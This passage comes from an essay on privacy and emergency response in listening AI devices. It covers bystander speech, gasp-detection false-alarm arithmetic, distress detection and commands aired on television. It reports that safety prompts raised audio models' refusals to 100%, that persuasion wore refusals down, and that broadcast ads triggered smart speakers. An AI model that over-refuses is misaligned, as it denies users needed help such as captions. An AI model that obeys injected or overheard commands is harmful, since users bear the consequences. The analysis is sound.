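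Safety instructions made this worse, in some cases raising refusals to 100%. Models refused less when they were given a written description of the background sounds, which suggests that they had been reacting to the spoken words and neglecting the other sounds. They also refused less when told to think through the whole scene first, with GPT-Audio's refusal rate dropping from 43% to 18%.

None of these clips tested privacy requests, but a crude privacy rule could fail in the same way. A model trained to refuse whenever it hears a medical word might stop captioning at "biopsy", so a deaf user would miss the most important word in the conversation. If the model also refuses to count speakers, the user can't tell whether one person or three are answering.

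### Five requests

| Request | Information needed | Best answer | Cost of wrongly refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize my meeting | What each participant said | A summary of the business, without private asides | The user loses the notes and may switch to a less careful app |
| Caption my friend for me (from a deaf user) | The friend's words, almost immediately | Every word, deleted after display | The user can't follow the conversation |
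| What did the next table say? | Strangers' words | "I don't report other people's conversations" | Usually only unsatisfied curiosity |
| Whose voice is that? | A match with an enrolled voice | The name of someone who agreed to be named, otherwise no name | A blind user may not know who has come in |
| Is my partner lying? | Facts that a voice doesn't contain | "I can't tell that from a voice", with an offer to help check a fact | Almost nothing |

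An assistant asked to summarize a meeting can't ignore everyone but its user. A model trained on SH-Bench's single-main-speaker setup might treat the user's colleagues as bystanders and summarize only one side of the discussion. The assistant needs to know who is taking part and that they have agreed to be recorded. A calendar invitation can supply the participants' names, but they still have to agree to the recording.

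When a deaf user talks with a friend, live captions should include everything the friend says, however private or offensive, because she has chosen to say it to the user. The user may also want the stray remarks that hearing people pick up in a café, and captions could reasonably show those if a hearing person in the same seat could make them out and the device doesn't save them. This reasoning doesn't cover looking up the next table's conversation an hour later, because a hearing person couldn't replay it either.

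SH-Bench counts "I don't know" as a correct answer to questions about a bystander, but that answer is a lie if the assistant has the transcript. The assistant can decline honestly by saying that it doesn't share what bystanders say. It should use the same words whether or not it heard anything, because a reply like "I heard them discussing a layoff, but I can't share it" reveals what they were discussing.

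A blind user may want to know who has walked in. Friends and relatives could enroll their voices and choose who the device may identify them to. When the match is uncertain, "This may be Dana" is better than confidently giving the wrong name. If no voice matches, the user can ask "Who's there?" and the visitor can decide whether to answer.

The partner question is the easiest to refuse, because any answer would probably be bad. Suppose, generously, that software could classify 80% of lies and 80% of true statements correctly, and that 5 statements in 100 are lies. It would flag 4 of the lies and 19 of the 95 true statements:

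4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17%

More than four in five accusations would be false. Software that detects a tense voice cannot distinguish lying from tiredness or from being upset about being questioned. The assistant can still talk with the user about why they are worried, since refusing to discuss the relationship at all would be unhelpful and a little cold.

### Monitoring a partner

A request as ordinary as "Summarize today" can be a way to spy on someone. It is usually harmless if the user wore the wristband all day, but not if they hid it in the bedroom and went to work. The assistant should therefore refuse to summarize a conversation its user wasn't part of, unless the people in it have agreed. Joseph Cox's watch summarized his partner's therapy session, which this rule would have prevented.

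A user could ask an assistant when their partner came home, whom they phoned and whether they sounded upset. Any one of these questions could be innocent, but asked every day they amount to surveillance. An assistant should decline to compile a record of another adult's movements, calls or moods without that person's agreement, even if it could answer from door sounds without using a transcript.

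The hard case is a user who records a partner's threats. Refusing to transcribe them could cost a victim evidence or delay a protective order. The rule about other people's conversations doesn't apply, because the user is part of this one. The assistant should produce an exact transcript, leave the original recording untouched and mention that recording laws differ by state. But an abusive partner could also submit a recording of the same argument, and the assistant often couldn't tell which of them was in danger. It should transcribe the recording for either person, but should not judge who is manipulative or dishonest.

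Secretly alerting a partner whenever a request looks suspicious would be risky, since a false alarm could set off the confrontation the alert was meant to prevent. A recording light that the user can't turn off gives the partner some protection without requiring the assistant to judge the relationship.

### Preventing capture

A refusal works only if the person asks that assistant. Bee's wearers can export their transcripts to other software, which may have no such rules, and a thief or a court can read a file without asking a model anything. Persistent users can also wear a refusal down. In *VoxSafeBench*, several turns of persuasion cut most models' refusals of harmful written requests to below 15%. Even without persuasion, small error rates add up. If the fine-tuned Step-Audio declines 96.1% of questions about a bystander and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers at least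 one of 20 questions is:

1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 55%

A device avoids all of these failures if it never captures the guest's words, or removes them before analysis. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a step in this direction with MeMic, a wearable that can record when triggered by speech instead of continuously. In a study of the device, the triggered version scored better on some measures of privacy and social fear. But if anyone's speech can trigger it, it would record throughout a dinner party. Only the wearer's voice should trigger recording, though even then the device would pick up other people's replies.

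The best argument against relying on prevention is that some of the most valuable uses need full access to speech. Captions need every word a friend says, and a person practicing clearer speech after a stroke may need the sound itself. But these uses don't justify a searchable record of the user's whole day. Both can work in sessions that the user starts for that purpose, with the device deleting the audio at the end unless the people recorded agree to keep it.

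Some private remarks will still be recorded. Two colleagues might stay behind after a recorded meeting, forget that the microphone is on, and start talking about a biopsy one of them had. No rule set in advance would have excluded that conversation, since both had agreed to the recording. The assistant should leave the biopsy out of the summary and offer to delete everything recorded after the meeting ended.

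## When a device should act on what it overhears

Suppose a guest stays overnight and her heart stops while everyone else is asleep. She would almost certainly want an ambulance. A speaker in the spare room could detect her gasping and call one, but not if it is set to ignore everyone except its user. The speaker might also pick up a scream through the wall, but someone in a violent home may be in more danger if police turn up. If it hears a voice on television telling it to unlock the front door, it should not obey.

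### Detecting cardiac arrest by sound

In about half of the cardiac arrests reported to 911, the person gasps for a few minutes, a reflex called agonal breathing. Chan, Rea and colleagues trained software to recognize it (*Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices*, 2019). They took 236 gasps from 162 emergency calls in the Seattle area, many of them recorded because a dispatcher asked the caller to hold the phone to the patient's mouth. They played the gasps amid household noise, up to six meters from an Echo and two phones, and the devices recorded 7,316 samples. For comparison, they used sleep laboratory recordings that included snoring and sleep apnea.

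The software detected 97.24% of the gasps and correctly rejected 99.51% of the other sounds. All of the original gasping came from one community and added up to about ten minutes.

The researchers then tested the software on 164 hours of audio from 35 people asleep at home. It wrongly flagged 515 segments of 2.5 seconds, about three an hour. Real gasps come three to six times a minute, so the researchers required a second gasp within 10 to 20 seconds. This left three false detections, and requiring a third gasp left none. The stricter rule makes a missed emergency a little more likely. If the software detects each gasp independently, it has a 92% chance of catching three in a row (0.9724³), but several minutes of gasping would give it more than one try.

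### A year of nights

Three mistakes in 164 hours sounds like very few. But a person who sleeps eight hours a night sleeps 2,920 hours a year, so if each mistake set off an alarm, the two-gasp rule would produce:

3 / 164 × 2,920 ≈ 53 false alarms per home per year

In 100,000 homes with one sleeper each, that is about 5.3 million a year. *Smartwatch based automatic detection of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, the plan for a Dutch project, puts US cardiac arrests outside hospitals at more than 1,000 a day, or roughly one per 1,000 people a year. By Chan and colleagues' figures, two-thirds happen at home and half involve gasping. If a third of those happen during the hours of sleep, the number the speakers could detect is:

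100,000 × 1/1,000 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 11

The speakers would raise nearly half a million false alarms for every real one.

The three-gasp rule is probably much better, but 164 hours is only about 20 nights. When a test of that length produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about three every 20 nights, at 95% confidence, which is again up to 53 per home per year. Showing that the rate is below one per home per year would take about three years of nights without a false alarm.

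The Dutch plan also points out that many people in cardiac arrest never gasp, and that the 2019 study didn't test alerting an ambulance service. Google later bought the researchers' company, Sound Life Sciences, which had hoped to identify cardiac arrests, according to GeekWire. But the cardiac arrest feature Google released for its Pixel Watch measures pulse and movement instead of sound.

### What a check before calling changes

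When the Pixel Watch detects a possible loss of pulse, it vibrates and displays a message, then adds a sound if the wearer doesn't respond. Pressing a button or deliberately moving the arm cancels the alert. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to call emergency services. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes a trial in which wearers cancelled 15 of 16 such alerts.

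If a spoken check worked equally well for the gasping detector, it would cut false calls from 53 per home per year to about three. Across 100,000 homes, that is still some 330,000 false calls a year, and the device would wake each sleeper about once a week to ask whether they needed help. Most people would turn it off. A check can protect the ambulance service from a poor detector's false alarms, but only by making the sleeper deal with them instead.

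A check works much better behind an accurate detector. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, report one mistaken emergency call in 21.67 years of wear and 67% sensitivity in simulated arrests. Over 100,000 years of wear, that would mean about 4,600 mistaken calls. There would also be about 100 real arrests, half of them with nobody present, and the watch would detect about 34 of those. In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a witnessed arrest and 4% an unwitnessed one, so the calls might save about five lives:

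34 × (0.20 − 0.04) ≈ 5

That is optimistic, because a watch can't start CPR as a witness can. The false-call rate is also based on a single call, so it could be several times higher or lower. Still, an ambulance service could reasonably debate whether to accept roughly 900 mistaken calls for each life saved.

The delay also reduces the chance of survival. Shah and Sunshine put the loss at 7% to 10% for each minute without resuscitation, so a 35-second delay reduces the chance by about 4% to 6%. The delay is still worthwhile because it avoids 15 of every 16 mistaken calls.

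Checking with the person first also lets engineers make a detector more sensitive. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested their company's fall detector, which sends short thermal videos with sound to Google's Gemini. If Gemini reports a fall, the device asks aloud, "Are you okay?" With an instruction not to count people who dropped out of view as having fallen, Gemini caught only four of nine visible staged falls in an occupied room. Without that instruction it caught all nine, but it also counted people who had deliberately lain down as having fallen. Asking a healthy person on the floor whether they are okay does little harm, so the more sensitive version seems better if the device always asks first.

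The device has to stop asking once it has an answer. The home robot in *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) gives a person 60 seconds to say "okay". If they do, it ignores the sign that prompted the question, such as lying on a sofa, until they get up, so it asks only once during a nap. False alarms can do harm even if they never reach an ambulance service. In a trial with older stroke survivors, *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* found that those who received more false heart alerts reported worse quality of life and less confidence in managing their health.

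People can also miss the question. Apple's Crash Detection uses the iPhone's microphone to check for the loud noise of a collision, along with other sensors. Apple says the device calls emergency services if nobody responds to a countdown. According to PhoneArena's *Don't hang up on emergency services if your iPhone automatically calls them*, skiing and roller coasters have triggered calls that users sometimes didn't notice. A deaf guest would miss a spoken question, as would someone who had left a film playing in an empty room. A speaker should therefore also flash a light and alert the phones of people in the house.

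### What products do now

Google's newest automatic feature, Breathing Emergency Detection, is available on Pixel Watches in several European countries. The watch vibrates, then sounds an alert with a 30-second countdown, then places a call (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2026, *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing*). To avoid false alerts from sleep apnea, the feature turns off once the wearer has been asleep for 30 minutes. It would therefore miss an emergency in the middle of the night, when a speaker that detected gasping would be most useful.

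Smart speakers are more cautious. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* says its speakers notify the user about smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass but can't contact emergency services themselves, though the user can do so from the app. An Echo also sends an alert, and Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs* tells users to listen to the attached recording and decide for themselves. An Echo can also ask whether to call Urgent Response, a paid service with human agents. Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs* says an agent normally has to speak to somebody before requesting an ambulance. If the call drops and nobody answers when the agent calls back, the agent asks the user's emergency contacts for permission.

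Alerting the user is a sensible design for smoke alarms, because a person can check the alarm before anyone sends a fire engine. But Google's and Amazon's alerts both include a recording, so if toast burns at a dinner party, the host could receive a clip of the guests talking. The software should keep only the band of frequencies that contains the alarm tone, which would still let the host hear whether the alarm was real.

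### Overheard violence

In 2017, a sheriff's office in New Mexico credited a smart home device with calling 911 while a man was assaulting his girlfriend. According to the sheriff's office, the man had asked her whether she had called the sheriff, and the device took this as a command. Officials said the call might have saved a life, but Amazon said an Echo couldn't have made it. The case of the two Amazon reviewers who believed they had heard a sexual assault is harder, because it is uncomfortable to defend a system in which people hear a possible rape and have no way to help.

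But software makes far more mistakes about violence than about smoke alarms. In *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that listens for screaming and crying, using methods that look years older than the paper's date. They trained it partly on clips from films, television and student actors, then tested it on recordings of volunteers' daily lives. Even after several filters, it produced a false alarm every three to four hours.

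One proposed solution is to send a clip to the user's friends, who decide whether to call the police. Friends can easily tell a film from an assault, so this would spare the police most of the false alarms. But the friends would also receive several clips a day of whoever happened to be near the phone. A language model that understood the words might do better, but it would still have to distinguish a threat from a joke, a rehearsal or a true-crime podcast.

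Even a correct detection can endanger the victim. A speaker that asks "Are you okay?" can help someone who has fallen, but after a blow the question reveals to the attacker that the device detected the attack. Amazon's Urgent Response can also alert an abuser. If a victim whispers "Alexa, call for help" and the call drops, the agent may call back on the Echo, overriding Do Not Disturb. If nobody answers, the agent contacts people on the emergency list, which might include the abuser. Users should be able to block callbacks for a particular call and choose different contacts for it.

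Automatic reporting would also check everyone's conversations at home for something the police could investigate, whereas a warrant for stored recordings normally starts with a suspected crime and a particular device. People who feared being reported might avoid talking at home about drug use or past violence, even when they wanted help.

Flock Safety, which sells surveillance equipment to police, piloted a similar feature that used outdoor microphones to detect human distress, including screaming. In a post that Techdirt republished, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the feature could summon armed police. The company dropped it in July 2026 after what it called "careful consideration and community consultation", and The Record's *Flock Safety kills acoustic system designed to detect 'human distress'* reports that only a small number of customers had ever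 had it. Police also face more convincing hoaxes. Diaz (2026), in *AI is making it harder to detect fake emergency calls*, reports that people are using AI to fake calls about shootings and other crimes. An automatic report would be even harder to check, because the dispatcher couldn't question a witness.

Neither Google nor Amazon lists screams or threats among the sounds its speakers report. AI developers' rules also generally discourage intervention. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since revised, tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out unauthorized whistleblowing for now, because the company doesn't think the models' judgment is good enough. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell police about a ChatGPT user who posed an imminent threat to others,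 but only after human reviewers had assessed the case. No developer appears to have published a rule for crimes that a household microphone picks up.

A device shouldn't report a suspected crime on its own, but it should make it easy for a person to ask for help. Mehta (2026), in *Android could soon let you trigger Emergency SOS without touching your phone*, found signs in an app's code that users may be able to call for help by saying "Help" three times. Google hasn't announced the feature. A phrase the user chooses would be safer around an abuser, who could easily learn a standard one. The phone should also give no audible reply.

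### Commands from a television

In January 2017, a San Diego news anchor repeated the words of a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and viewers complained that their Echos had tried to order dollhouses too. That April, a Burger King commercial asked Google's assistant about the Whopper, and viewers' Google Home speakers began reading out the Wikipedia entry. Google blocked the commercial within hours, but Burger King soon aired altered versions that triggered the speakers again.

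Somebody had said the wake word in these cases, so they weren't false wakes, and a perfect detector would have responded too. A wake word shows that someone may be addressing the device, but not who is speaking or what they are entitled to ask for.

AI developers already have a principle that applies to overheard instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes a "chain of command" in which an instruction's authority depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user. A model should treat instructions inside quoted text, files and other untrusted material as information rather than commands. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to delete everything, the model should report the instruction without following it.

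Sound makes the principle harder to apply. An email reaches the model separately from the user's request, but the host, a visitor and a television all reach it through the same microphone. Matching voiceprints helps to tell them apart, but it is sometimes wrong, and a recording of the host could match the host's voiceprint. Amazon has also described comparing the sound from many Echos, since thousands of identical requests at the same moment probably come from a broadcast, but this wouldn't catch a request from a video playing in one home.

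The device should decide how much proof to require based on what the command would do. Anyone should be able to set a timer, because a mistake does almost no harm. Sending a voice message, buying something, unlocking a door or reading out a transcript should require a tap on the user's phone, even if the voice sounds like the user's. Anyone should also be able to stop the notes or call for help. A television might occasionally trigger a call for help, but a human agent can recognize that the sound is from a film.

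A device that stores transcripts has to apply the same rule when it reads them later. If a visitor says over dinner, "Send everyone my new address," and the user asks the assistant the next morning to deal with anything outstanding, the assistant can mention the visitor's request but shouldn't send the address until the user agrees.

### Ignore, ask, alert or call

| Response | When to use it | Example | Cost of a mistake |
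|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Private talk, possible crimes and commands from a broadcast | A couple shouts in the next room | Somebody who needs help has to ask for it |
| Ask | A possible medical emergency, or a risky command from an uncertain source | A thud followed by silence | An unnecessary question |
| Alert the user | A danger that the user can check | A smoke alarm while nobody is home | A glance at a phone |
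| Call for help | Strong evidence of a medical emergency and no answer, or a clear request from anyone | Repeated gasping and no reply | An ambulance crew's time |

The main difficulty is deciding how a device should treat silence after it asks a question. After a command to unlock the door, it should treat silence as a no. After repeated gasping, it should treat silence as further evidence of an emergency. If it detects possible violence, it shouldn't ask aloud, so it can't use the lack of an answer as evidence.

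An accurate detector might need 30 or 40 seconds to hear three gasps from the guest in the spare room. The speaker should then ask whether she is all right and ring the host's phone at the same time, since the host is close enough to start CPR. If neither responds within 35 seconds, it should call an ambulance and tell the dispatcher that the report is automatic and unconfirmed. No speaker should be able to call an ambulance by itself until its maker has tested it over hundreds of years' worth of nights in ordinary bedrooms, which a few hundred thousand homes could provide in one night.
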